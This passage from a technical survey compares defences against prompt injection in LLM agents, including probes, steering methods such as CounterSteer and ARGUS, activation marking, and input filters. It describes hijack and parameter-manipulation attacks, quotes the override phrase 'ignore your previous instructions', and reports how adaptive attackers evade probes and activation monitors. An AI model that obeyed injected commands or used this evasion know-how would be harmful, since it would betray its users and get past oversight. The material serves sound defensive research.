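The additions work because they stop position and formatting from predicting the answer. In a separate comparison, adding only clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57 to 22 percent, while adding the same number of clean turns from other points in the conversation reduced it only to 45 percent. Fomin's remedies mostly left the examples unchanged and aimed to keep the probe from using the features that distinguished them.

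Operators can use a probe as a quick first check that passes suspicious outputs to a slower one, so each false alarm sends a harmless output to the slower check. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. If 1 percent of tool outputs contained attacks, the standard probe at its default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million outputs in familiar applications to the second check, compared with 74,000 for the matched probe.

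An operator could also set a stricter threshold, which would hide much of the problem. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of a new application's own harmless outputs, the standard probe caught 87 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the matched probe caught 74 percent. With a threshold set on the training applications instead, the two were about equal in new applications (80 and 82 percent), and the matched probe did better in familiar ones (95 percent against 79). Most of that gain came from changing the classifier, which raised the rate to 91 percent without the new data.

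The position shortcut may also explain why two studies disagree about where the signal comes from. Zou and colleagues found that PIShield did not work well at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, and concluded that the tuning is critical. Dong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.964 from Qwen3-8B before instruction tuning, and concluded that the knowledge is already there. PIShield reads isolated texts, so it can't use position in a conversation, but the exposure probe on the untuned Qwen3-8B could have scored well by using position and length.

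Gupta and Tembey's test also removed position as a clue, because all their prompts had the same layout. Their exposure probes, trained on AgentDojo, scored 0.836 overall on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. Both scores were well below those on AgentDojo itself, although the unfamiliar prompt format could account for some of the drop.

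## Can editing activations stop a prompt injection?

A probe can detect an injection, but it doesn't stop the model from acting on it. If injected text works by adding to the model's activations, the most direct remedy is to subtract what it adds. The role-steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b was encouraging because pushing a hidden command away from the user role nearly stopped the agent from obeying it. But the researchers knew in advance what the command was and which tokens contained it. A defender needs a vector that works on commands nobody has located yet and still lets the model use the rest of the page.

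### Subtracting a vector at every untrusted token

CounterSteer, which Russinovich developed at Microsoft, steers every token of a tool's output, so it doesn't have to find the injected command. The software that runs an agent already tracks where tool output begins and ends, so the defence needs no detector that an attacker could fool.

The vector comes from test cases in which the model follows some embedded instructions and resists others. Russinovich varied how much authority each instruction claimed, from none to an explicit statement that it replaced the user's request. The instructions also differed in voice, requested action, and whether the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the document. The vector is the mean activation for followed instructions minus the mean for resisted ones, after removing differences between the source documents. It is meant to capture whether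 the model obeys an instruction, whereas many detectors check only whether one is present.

At three layers of the model, each token of tool output then gets the edit

h' = ‖h‖ · (h − s·d) / ‖h − s·d‖

where *d* is the vector scaled to length 1 and *s* is the dose, the amount to subtract. The rest of the formula restores the activation's original length. For example, h = (3, 4) has length 5. Subtracting s·d = (3, 0) gives (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The edit doesn't touch the user's request or the model's reply, though the reply attends to the edited tokens.

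Because of the rescaling, the same dose turns a long activation less than a short one. In this example, the activation (3, 4) turns by 37 degrees, while (6, 8), which has the same direction but twice the length, turns by only 16. In gpt-oss-20b, the activations of injected instructions were 6 to 18 percent longer than was typical for the surrounding text, so the edit is slightly weaker on the tokens the defender most needs to change.

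### Testing whether the vector controls behaviour

A drop in successful attacks would be weak evidence that the vector controls obedience, because Mogford found that large random changes can also stop an attack. Russinovich therefore required that subtracting each vector make the model follow fewer injections and that adding it make the model follow more. The model also had to keep acting about as often as before, since a model that refuses everything resists every attack.

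Adding the vector raised the attack success rate from 13.5 to 55.8 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5 to 82.7 percent on GLM-4.5-Air. It raised the rate by 14 percentage points on Qwen3-30B and by 11 to 22 points on gpt-oss-20b. On Gemma-4-31B, the test attacks already succeeded every time, so the rate could not rise and the model could pass only half of the test.

Most candidate vectors failed at some stage. One separated attacks cleanly, but attacks still succeeded about 30 percent of the time when it was subtracted. The direction from tool text to user text changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b, and Russinovich added a small amount of it to that model's final vector. The same kind of direction had no effect on Qwen3-30B, so the role-steering result may not hold for other models.

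GLM-4.5-Air's vector missed a different target, which was that vectors computed from separate parts of the data should be similar, with an agreement score of about 0.70. This model's vectors scored only 0.31 to 0.33. Russinovich used the vector anyway because it passed the behavioural tests. That is defensible, since the agreement score was only meant to rank candidates, but it makes the procedure less automatic than it sounds.

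It is also necessary to compare against random vectors, because even random directions increased compliance in *Who is In Charge?*. In Russinovich's tests, random vectors never increased attack success. On one set of 141 attacks, 2.6 percent succeeded with the fitted vector and 19.1 percent with a random vector of the same size. The comparison used only six random vectors, too few for statistical significance.

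### Results on five models

Russinovich distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a *hijack*, the agent calls a tool that the attacker chose. In *parameter manipulation*, it calls the right tool but with a value from the attacker, such as a different recipient for an email. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with CounterSteer. Each result in the web-page columns comes from about 50 attacks that were not used to fit the vector. The last column is the share of ordinary AgentDojo performance that the model kept.

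| Model | AgentDojo | Web-page hijack | Web-page parameter | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 → 7.9 | 98.1 → 0 | 96.2 → 13.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 → 7.2 | 98.1 → 0 | 100 → 17.3 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 → 0.6 | 86.5 → 0 | 96.2 → 3.8 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 → 5.6 | Too few attacks worked | 80.8 → 1.9 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 → 5.0 | 21.2 → 3.8 | No usable dose | 100 |

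These are large reductions for a single fixed vector per layer. Attack success also fell sharply on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark for agents, from 39.3 to 3.1 percent on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.2 to 2.1 percent on Qwen3-30B. On GLM-4.5-Air, attack success fell from 15.6 to 6.7 percent, but the model kept only 78.8 percent of its ordinary performance.

The method failed outright in one case, parameter attacks on web pages against Llama-3.1-8B. These attacks always succeeded, and Russinovich found no dose that stopped them and left the model usable. Llama's perfect score in the last column also means little, because the model could complete only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks to begin with. On GLM-4.5-Air, hijacks spread over several turns still succeeded 78.1 percent of the time with the defence, compared with 94.8 percent without it.

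On gpt-oss-20b, all 14 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded despite the defence were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. The attacks failed in the other 141 cases. Russinovich treats such tasks as outside the defence's scope, because the user has given the document authority and obeying it is arguably correct. He drew this distinction after looking at the failures, but he sorted the cases by the user's request alone and applied the same rule to the undefended model. An operator whose users make such requests would still need another defence.

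### Why parameter attacks survive

Most of the other surviving attacks on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B manipulated a parameter. To find out why, Russinovich looked for where a probe could predict whether the attack would work. Over the injected text, the probes did little better than chance (AUROC 0.527). When the model wrote the attacker's value into the tool call, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.90. Typically, the model quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted the value, about 1,300 characters into its output.

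An edit to the web page's tokens may therefore come too early to remove the decision, though a nonlinear probe might still find an earlier trace of it. Steering the model's own output did not help either, with 4 of 65 attacks succeeding instead of 5. The defence's effect also depended on the attack's wording. It made attacks that claimed authority 65 to 79 percent less successful, but a bare instruction only 34 percent less successful. A line that looks like a correction to a bill may contain little of the command-like quality that the vector removes.

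### What the subtraction costs

The defence harms an agent that has to reason about what it retrieves more than the AgentDojo scores suggest. When Russinovich put multiple-choice questions inside the steered text, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 70.2 percent. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 91.2 percent. Compliance with formatting instructions fell from 67.2 to 52.0 percent, but those instructions were inside the steered text, where the defence is supposed to weaken them.

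Summaries are harder to judge. Another language model rated only 38.5 percent of the steered model's outputs on harmless web pages as equivalent to the unsteered model's. But when the unsteered model repeated the task, only 46.2 percent of its new outputs were rated equivalent to its first ones, so ordinary variation in wording caused much of the apparent loss.

Two random vectors the same size as the fitted vector reduced ordinary performance on AgentDojo by 22 and 27 percentage points, while the fitted vector reduced it by 14.5 points in an earlier run. The size of the edit seems to cause much of the damage. A better direction could still help if it stopped attacks with a smaller edit.

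### Too weak, adequate and damaging doses

A small example shows what the defender has to balance. Suppose later layers treat a token as an instruction when its first number is above 3, and can use its content only when its second number is at least 1. A token in an injected command is at (8, 4) and one in ordinary text is at (1, 3). Leaving out the rescaling, the defender subtracts *m* times v = (3, 1) from both:

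| Dose *m* | Command token | Ordinary token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 4) | (1, 3) | The model obeys the command |
| 1 | (5, 3) | (−2, 2) | Too weak: the model still obeys |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (−5, 1) | Adequate: the model ignores the command and can use the text |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−8, 0) | Damaging: the model can't use the ordinary text |

Prompts affect some tokens more than others, so there may be no single dose that works for all of them. For example, another command token at (11, 4) would need a dose of 3, which would ruin the ordinary token.

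Real models can have an equally narrow range. With Qwen3-30B on AgentDojo, Russinovich measured the following at the chosen dose of 12 and above it, in a run where 45.7 percent of attacks succeeded without the defence:

| Dose | Attack success | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.4% | −5.4 points |
| 14 | 3.3% | −19.6 points |
| 16 | At least 1.1% | −39.3 points |

On gpt-oss-20b, reducing the dose by a fifth raised the success rate of web-page parameter attacks from 9.6 to 59.6 percent. A much weaker dose seemed worse than no defence, with 92.3 percent of attacks succeeding compared with 80.8 percent, but the difference was only 6 attacks out of 52.

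A dose and vector chosen on familiar attacks can also do worse on new ones. During development, an alternative version of CounterSteer let through half as many web-page parameter attacks as the final version (6.3 percent compared with 12.6). On held-out attacks, it let through 16.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the final version. That test had only 24 attacks, but the alternative also did worse on two other held-out sets, and Russinovich rejected it.

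### Choosing the strength as the model runs

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (2026) uses a similar idea to CounterSteer. It trains a probe at each layer to tell whether the model is carrying out the original task or the injected one, then derives a single steering vector that favours the original task. The probes' signal carried over to other models, attack wordings and benchmarks. The abstract reports that the vector significantly reduced successful injections and preserved general instruction-following, but gives no figures for either.

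*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength instead. It works with models that take images, video or audio as well as text. An attacker can put a command in a picture or speak it in a recording, where text-only filters would miss it.

To find a direction, ARGUS gave the model inputs that contained an injection, followed by either the right answer for the user or the answer the attacker wanted. A probe on the last token could tell the two apart almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because the answers themselves were different. The better evidence is that steering along the probe's direction made the model follow the attacker less, and steering the other way made it follow the attacker more. Further probes, perpendicular to the first, worked nearly as well. ARGUS combines several of these directions, with weights trained to keep the answers to the user correct.

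Unlike CounterSteer, ARGUS steers the tokens of the reply. The first token gets a fixed push. For each later token, the edit is

h' = h − α·w, where α = max(0, (w·h + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

Here *w* and *b* are the weights and bias of a probe whose score w·h + b is positive when the model is following the attacker, and *τ* is a safety margin. The formula lowers the score to −τ and leaves any token already at or below that score unchanged. For example, let w = (3, 1), b = −11 and τ = 3. A token at (5, 3) scores 7, so α = (7 + 3)/10 = 1, and the token moves to (2, 2), which scores −3.

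Two further probes surround the steering. One checks whether the input contains an injection, and ARGUS steers only if it does. The other checks the finished reply and replaces it with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker. The results, in percent, were:

| Input | Attack success | Right answers under attack | Right answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.1 → 0.1 | 30.9 → 46.3 | 49.6 → 49.6 |
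| Video | 28.2 → 0.1 | 25.4 → 37.8 | 37.6 → 37.6 |
| Audio | 12.6 → 0.0 | 45.6 → 58.0 | 65.7 → 65.7 |

The adaptive strength contributed surprisingly little to this. With a fixed strength, attack success was at most 0.7 percent, and the share of right answers under attack changed by less than one percentage point. The scores in the last column are unchanged because the first probe kept steering off for almost all harmless inputs. Without the final check, attack success on images would have been 4.3 percent.

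The test attacks also all told the model to ignore all other instructions and print some random strings, although the training attacks had used different commands. An injection that the first probe missed would trigger no steering, a risk that CounterSteer avoids by steering everything. Russinovich tried to apply ARGUS's strength rule to text but did not get a valid measurement.

### Marking text as data inside the model

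Subtraction is meant to undo the effect of injected text without training the model. Other methods add a signal that means "this is data" and train the model, or a component attached to it, to respond to that signal. The signal is added directly to the activations, so an attacker who controls only text can't forge or delete it, though the text can still influence how the model responds.

Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, put a small trainable network before every layer of Qwen3.5-9B except the first. The operator's software marks untrusted text, and the networks edit the activations of the marked tokens only:

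h' = h + f(h)

The network *f* makes two compressed versions of the activation, each with 128 numbers, multiplies them together and expands the result to full size. Its correction therefore depends on the token's current activation. If *f* gave the same output for every token, the method would be constant steering with a separate vector at each layer. The model's weights never change, so text without a mark goes through the original model.

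Penman trained the overlay on tasks such as summarising a passage that contained a planted instruction. The target was the unmodified model's output for the same passage without the instruction. For clean passages, the target was the model's normal answer, so that the mark would have no effect when there was no attack.

These are some of the results, in percent. The SEP benchmark plants a harmless question in the data. *Utility* is how often the model answers the user's questions. *Separation* measures how well it ignores questions in the data, counting only those it answers when the user asks them. TensorTrust consists of attacks that people wrote for an online game, and the AlpacaFarm column covers four standard attacks.

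| Defence | SEP separation | SEP utility | TensorTrust attack success | AlpacaFarm attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 92.5 | 35.3 | 99.0 |
| One trained vector per layer | 98.4 | 92.9 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8 | 93.1 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning, special marker tokens | 98.1 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, text delimiters | 97.4 | 80.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

The SEP scores overstate how well all the trained methods work, because the benchmark resembles Penman's training data. The other tests used unfamiliar attacks. On AgentDojo, the overlay cut attack success from 12.8 percent to 0 and changed ordinary performance by less than a point. It also barely affected reading comprehension (48.4 compared with 48.8), and the model still copied all 500 marked test passages exactly. On TensorTrust, the model granted access about four points less often when given the correct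 code. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, where TensorTrust attack success fell from 68.9 to 4.4 percent.

The trained-vector row is the most relevant to the steering view. A constant vector at each layer did nearly as well on SEP and still stopped most of the other attacks. In a separate test, a simple linear edit matched the full overlay on almost everything. Training an edit and putting it in the right place seem to matter more than making it complicated.

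A constant vector did much worse than the network when the mark had to change the meaning of text without destroying it. In an early version of one experiment, Penman marked code as being in a different programming language, using marks for sixteen languages, and asked the model to copy it. With constant vectors, the model wrote in the marked language 97 percent of the time but attempted the original program's task only 5 percent of the time. With the network, it attempted the task 58 percent of the time. The constant vectors were about as large as the activations, so they overwrote the information about what the code was for, much like the damaging dose in the worked example.

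Two other methods also mark data, but they retrain the model too. AIR, by Kariyappa and Suh (2025), adds a trained vector at every layer to show how much privilege a token has. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues (2025), rotates the starting vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but a dot product of 0 with the original. A model that hadn't been trained on such vectors would presumably process them poorly.

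| Method | Change | Where | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterSteer | Subtracts a fixed vector | Tool output, three layers | Unchanged |
| ARGUS | Pushes with varying strength | Reply, some middle layers | Unchanged |
| Semantic Overlays | Adds a trained correction | Marked text, every layer but the first | Unchanged |
| AIR | Adds a trained privilege vector | Every layer | Retrained |
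| ASIDE | Rotates starting vectors | Data tokens, before the first layer | Retrained |

Penman describes the constant-vector test as the closest analogue of AIR's privilege vectors. The test's results suggest that much of AIR's benefit might be available without retraining, but Penman did not run AIR itself.

The theorem that rules out perfect prevention assumes that a model represents instructions and data in the same way. Marking methods make the model represent them differently, so the theorem doesn't apply. These methods still aren't necessarily secure, because attention carries information from the marked text to the reply.

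### Why an earlier attempt at marking failed

Marking has not always worked. Ackerman and Panickssery tried it against many-shot jailbreaking. They hoped that Llama-3.1-8B would resist the fake examples if its activations marked them as written by the user. They tried a vector connected with the model's recognition of its own text, and others that contrasted the user with the assistant. At every layer and strength they tested, the vectors either failed to weaken the attack or also disrupted the model's normal use of examples.

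They thought the model might be treating the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so they fine-tuned it with the vectors in place, a method they called residual-stream colouring. Some of the vectors were random, chosen to avoid the main directions along which ordinary text varies. Others were trained, either together with the model or while the model was kept fixed. None of these versions reliably beat fine-tuning without the vectors.

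Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to read the colours. It learned to perfectly identify the tokens coloured as the assistant's, and could handle close variants of that task, such as giving only the first of these tokens. But this training did not help it refuse jailbreaks, so a model can detect a mark without using it to decide what to do.

Nobody has compared these attempts directly with the later ones, but constant vectors can't be the whole problem, since Penman's trained vectors worked well. The later methods had an easier task. An injection comes from text that the model should never obey, so one rule covers all of it. In a many-shot jailbreak, the fake examples are in the user's message, and users are allowed to give instructions and examples, so the model can't ignore the fake ones just because the user wrote them. If the belief equation is right, adding more examples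 should also eventually outweigh any fixed vector.

The standard for success was different too. Ackerman and Panickssery wanted to beat fine-tuning, which already left little room for improvement. CounterSteer would not have met that standard at stopping attacks. On two held-out sets of attacks on gpt-oss-20b, it let through 1.3 and 4.5 percent, while a fine-tuned defence called SecAlign let through none. In Penman's tests, fine-tuning stopped about as many attacks as the overlay but made the model worse at answering extra questions from the user. The later methods' main advantage is that they don't change the model's weights and, in Penman's case, preserve more of its usefulness.

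### Attackers who know the defence

These defences have faced very different amounts of adaptive testing. ARGUS assumes an attacker who can't see the model's weights, and its main tests didn't include adaptive attacks. Russinovich ran no adaptive attacks on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air.

On the other three models, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of an attacker that rewrote its injections against the live agent. The rate fell from 67.3 to 17.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0 to 18.8 percent on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7 to 30.7 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. A search over 24 wordings for each task on gpt-oss-20b found a successful hijack in 3 of 18 cases and a successful parameter attack in 13 of 18. An attacker who had the exact vector and optimised a string of text to add to each injection succeeded in 2 of 52 hijack attempts. This attacker optimised only once per case, so a more persistent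 one might do better.

An attacker model that rewrote injections against Penman's overlay succeeded on 10.8 percent of items, compared with 97 percent without the overlay. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72 percent of 50 items using optimised strings, even though standard attacks on the same benchmark had almost never worked. Training the overlay against such attacks for 300 more steps reduced that success rate to 14 percent.

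## Do activation-level defences beat input filters?

An input filter needs only the text, so anyone can put one in front of any model, including a closed one. In the few direct comparisons so far, neither input filters nor activation-level defences consistently perform better. The result depends largely on how many false alarms the operator can accept and how closely the attacks resemble the training data.

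### How input filters work

The simplest filters are rules. A security team writes patterns for phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", and the filter blocks any text that matches one. Rules are fast and precise on wording they cover, but a paraphrase or a translation gets past them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the rules of the open-source filter prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92 percent of the commands that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler injections without such words.

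A small text classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Classifiers handle paraphrased attacks better than rules do, but they often flag harmless text that mentions attacks, such as a question about how to block prompt injections. The NotInject benchmark, released with another classifier called PIGuard, measures this problem using harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

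Catching paraphrases without raising more false alarms is hard. When Munirathinam added a matcher that recognises synonyms, prompt-shield caught far more attacks on one benchmark, but its false-positive rate on NotInject rose from 0.9 to 3.8 percent. Filters, like probes, can also learn the dataset instead of the attack. Another of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, scored perfectly on artificial documents made for the project, but in a set of 50 new documents it caught none of the 30 that contained injections.

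The third kind of filter is a language model acting as a judge. The operator asks it whether a text contains an injection, and it can take the user's task into account. Fomin tested four versions of the instruction on Llama-3.1-8B, which caught between 11 and 93 percent of indirect injections depending on the wording. The version that caught 93 percent told the model to act as a security analyst. With that version, the model also flagged 18.9 percent of harmless text, including 91.1 percent of one set of ordinary emails.

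Agents and long documents make filtering harder. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, compared several filters on AgentDojo and on a set of government reports for the model to summarise. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a judge that applies a written policy. The numbers are percentages:

| Filter | AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo attack success | Attack success in long reports |
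|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 22 | 86 |
| Prompt Guard | 40 | 13 | 86 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 6 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 73 | 7 | 23 |
| AgentWatcher | 71 | 1 | 6 |

Prompt Guard stopped fewer than half of the AgentDojo attacks and made the agent much less useful. PIGuard did well on AgentDojo, but on a benchmark for web agents it reduced the score on harmless tasks from 99 to 8 percent. Neither classifier helped much with long reports.

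AgentWatcher, the team's own method, combines a model's internals with a check of the text. It uses the model's attention weights to find the passages that most influenced the agent's latest action, then gives only those passages to a judge, which uses a list of rules to decide whether there is an attack. The attention weights can come from a separate open model, so the method also works for closed agents.

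Performance varies as much on web pages. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), two of the text detectors missed almost every malicious passage. When GPT-4o checked screenshots for injections, it caught more than 90 percent of the attacks in two sets and none in two others.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests both defences on the same texts and at the same false-positive rate. The AgentDojo figures for CounterSteer and PIGuard come from different models and attacks, so they don't show which defence is better. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests detectors at low false-positive rates, because a detector with a good overall score can still block too much legitimate work.

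Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents and one contains an injection. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5 percent would flag about 500 harmless documents and at most one attack, so more than 99 percent of its alarms would be false. At a rate of 1 percent it would raise about 100 false alarms, and at 0.4 percent about 40.

Each detector should also face attacks designed to beat it. An attack designed to beat a probe tests the probe, but provides little evidence about how well a text classifier would detect attacks designed to beat the classifier.

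A probe on the protected model adds almost no computation, while an input filter runs a second model on every text. The protected model already computes the activations, so the probe only has to multiply them by its weights. But only the model's provider, or someone who runs an open model on their own hardware, can read those activations.

Fomin suggests that operators of closed models could run a small open model alongside and probe that instead, as Dong and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. This is in effect an input filter that contains a probe, and it loses most of the compute advantage, since a model with 8 billion parameters is over 90 times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2. Fomin also suggests using a probe during development and then training a text classifier to imitate it.

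### A probe where the model seems to decide

The most striking result in favour of probes comes from *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu et al., September 2026). The researchers wanted to find the layer at which a model commits to obeying an injection. They told Qwen3-4B to act as a customer-service agent for a fictional company and answer only questions about its products, then sent it messages telling it to do something else.

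When the model obeyed an injected instruction, the researchers reran the prompt and replaced the activation of its last token, at one layer, with the average activation from runs in which the model had resisted. This made little difference up to layer 18 of 36, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 92 percent of these cases. Yet a probe could detect the attack from the first layer. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap between the layers where a role becomes readable and those where editing it changes the model's action.

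Because large random changes can also stop an attack, Wen and colleagues tested attack prompts that succeeded only some of the time. Replacing the activation with the average from cases where the model resisted raised the share of resistant answers from 57 to 93 percent, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 15 percent. The effect therefore depended on the activation's content, not just on disrupting it.

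If the decision becomes visible at layer 24, a probe there should be a good detector. The researchers tested this with 100 harmless messages written with the vocabulary of attacks, the kind of text that fools filters. The probe at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at the first layer and 0.892 at the last. ProtectAI's openly available text classifier for prompt injections scored 0.709 on the same messages.

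The layer 24 probe also caught every attack in which numbers replaced some of the letters. The first-layer probe caught only 13.3 percent of these, presumably because it was responding to particular words.

The gap between 0.993 and 0.709 probably overstates the advantage of reading activations. Wen and colleagues trained their probe for this one model and setting, but used the text classifier without retraining it. Fomin's experiments showed how much worse a probe can perform on data from an unfamiliar source. A fairer test would have compared the probe with a text classifier trained on the same messages.

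Wen and colleagues then simulated an attacker who had full access to the probe and aimed the attack at it. They set each detector to a false-positive rate of 5 percent and measured recall, the share of attacks it caught:

| Detector | Ordinary attacks | Attacks aimed at the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 24 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| ProtectAI text classifier | 0.625 | 0.600 |

After the attack, the text classifier caught more than the probe did. But nobody aimed an attack at the text classifier, so this result doesn't show that text classifiers resist adaptive attackers better. The test may also have included only about 40 attacks, since all four rates are multiples of 1/40 before rounding. In that case, the text classifier caught just one fewer than before.

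The result does support using both detectors, since an attack that beat the probe had little effect on the classifier. Munirathinam similarly found that an attack designed to beat one text-level detector reduced its detection rate from 100 percent to zero, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20 examples. Neither study tested an attack aimed at every detector at once.

Wen and colleagues' account of where the decision happens may also apply mostly to short exchanges. On more varied attacks from two public datasets, the edit at layer 24 changed only 12.2 percent of outcomes, though a random edit changed only 1.1 percent. For agents with tools, a probe still detected perfectly whether a tool's output contained an injection. Predicting whether the agent would obey it was much harder, with an AUROC of 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. Editing a single token also worked no better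 than a random change. The researchers think an agent's decision is spread over several steps of its output.

### The same texts and the same false alarms

Fomin compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with three text-level tools, each time setting the probe to the tool's own false-positive rate. The judge here is Llama-3.1-8B with a simple instruction. The last three columns give the percentage of attacks detected:

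| False-positive rate | Detector | Indirect injections | Jailbreaks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 36.7 |
| 0.4% | Probe | 20.5 | 20.4 | 45.8 |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard | 27.4 | 28.9 | 97.4 |
| 3.0% | Probe | 60.4 | 55.6 | 63.9 |
| 4.4% | Judge | 7.1 | 60.0 | 85.8 |
| 4.4% | Probe | 64.9 | 62.7 | 67.0 |

At the strictest setting, Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe. This contradicts the claim in Fomin's summary that the probe leads on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates. The probe clearly outperforms Prompt Guard 2 on injections at false-positive rates of 3.0 and 4.4 percent. But if one document in 10,000 contained an injection, those rates would produce about 300 and 440 false alarms per attack, compared with 40 at the strictest setting.

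The probe's two wins also came against fairly weak baselines. Llama Guard was designed to recognise harmful content, not injections, and the judge used one of the least effective instructions. With three worked examples in its instructions, the judge caught 46.0 percent of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5 percent. The probe caught 68.2 percent at about the same rate, which is still a clear win but a much smaller one. In the probe's favour, Fomin always tested it on datasets it had not seen in training, whereas the makers of the text tools may have trained them on some of the same public data.

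Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard can't take in the descriptions of an agent's tools at any threshold, so Fomin could not run them on InjecAgent. The probe detected 24.3 percent of those attacks at the strictest setting and 87.9 percent at a false-positive rate of 3.0 percent.

Kale and Vishwanath removed the difference in training data. They trained a very simple text filter on the same AgentDojo conversations as their improved probe. The filter counts the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, gives more weight to rarer ones, and passes the counts to a logistic regression. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of normal tool outputs, using either the training applications or the application under test. These are the median percentages of successful attacks caught across six models:

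| Application and source of threshold | Probe | Word-count filter |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, training applications | 95 | 100 |
| Familiar, its own traffic | 94 | 96 |
| New, training applications | 82 | 38 |
| New, its own traffic | 74 | 87 |

The filter does better in three of the four cases, though it uses no information about the model and very little about language. It fails when the operator reuses a threshold from other applications, because its scores are on a different scale in the new one. The operator can fix this by setting the threshold on the new application's traffic, which requires no examples of attacks. With the threshold set this way, a version of the filter trained without the clean twins and look-alikes did even better, catching 99 percent of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 87 percent for the standard probe.

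AgentDojo's attacks reuse a few templates, which suits a filter that counts words. When Kale and Vishwanath removed the template and left only the attacker's request, the filter separated attacks from clean text less well than the probe in new applications (AUROC 0.78 against 0.85). At the default threshold, the filter caught none of these requests, while the probe caught 58 percent. A probe may therefore be worth using against attacks with unfamiliar wording, which a benchmark built from templates hardly tests.

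The additional training data helped the filter as much as it helped the probe. In familiar applications, the filter flagged 4 percent of harmless look-alikes, down from 81 percent. Some of the failings researchers have found in probes therefore come from the training data, and switching to a text filter would not remove them.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Adaptive attackers have defeated most published text-level defences. Munirathinam cites one study in which attacks beat all eight defences tested and another in which they beat twelve. Adaptive attackers have also defeated activation monitors.

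Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, compared the two kinds directly. They studied jailbreaks of Qwen2.5-7B, not prompt injections, and the monitors checked the model's responses. Each had a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses that each monitor missed under one automated attack, in an ordinary version and in a version adapted to the monitor:

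| Monitor | What it reads | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88 | 79 |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 75 | 93 |
| Secret-key monitor | Activations | 68 | 37 |

The ordinary probe outperformed both text monitors until the attacker adapted, and then it was the worst of the four. Aremu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's predictability, since anyone who trains a probe on the same model will find nearly the same direction.

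Their own monitor avoids this by making the direction random. They fine-tuned the model so that its activations point along a secret direction when a response breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. The monitor then measures the cosine similarity between the activations and that direction. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still doesn't know which direction to avoid. The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points.

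The 37 percent figure makes the method look better than it is. The ordinary attack got past the same monitor 68 percent of the time, and an attacker who knows about the monitor can still use that attack. Unless the two tests differed in some other way, the success rate to plan for is at least 68 percent. By the same reasoning, the rates for the other methods are 90, 88 and 93 percent, so the secret key still helps, but it cuts the attacker's success rate by much less than half. The attackers also could not query the deployed monitor, and the researchers make no claim about attackers who can.

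### What providers deploy

Model providers can use probes and classifiers together. Besides Anthropic's injection probes, Kale and Vishwanath cite accounts from Anthropic and Google of production systems that put probes in front of larger classifiers. The probes in those systems look for risks other than injections. This arrangement cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold.

A judge takes about a second per text, so it would need about 278 hours of computing to check a million tool outputs. In familiar applications, Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe would send the judge only about 21,000 of those outputs, which would take under six hours to check, and would still catch 95 percent of the successful attacks.

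A second check also reduces false alarms. Suppose a probe flags 500 harmless documents out of 10,000, and the second check wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless documents. Ten false alarms remain, assuming that the documents that triggered the probe are no more likely than other harmless documents to trigger the second check. But an article that quotes a prompt injection might well trigger both.

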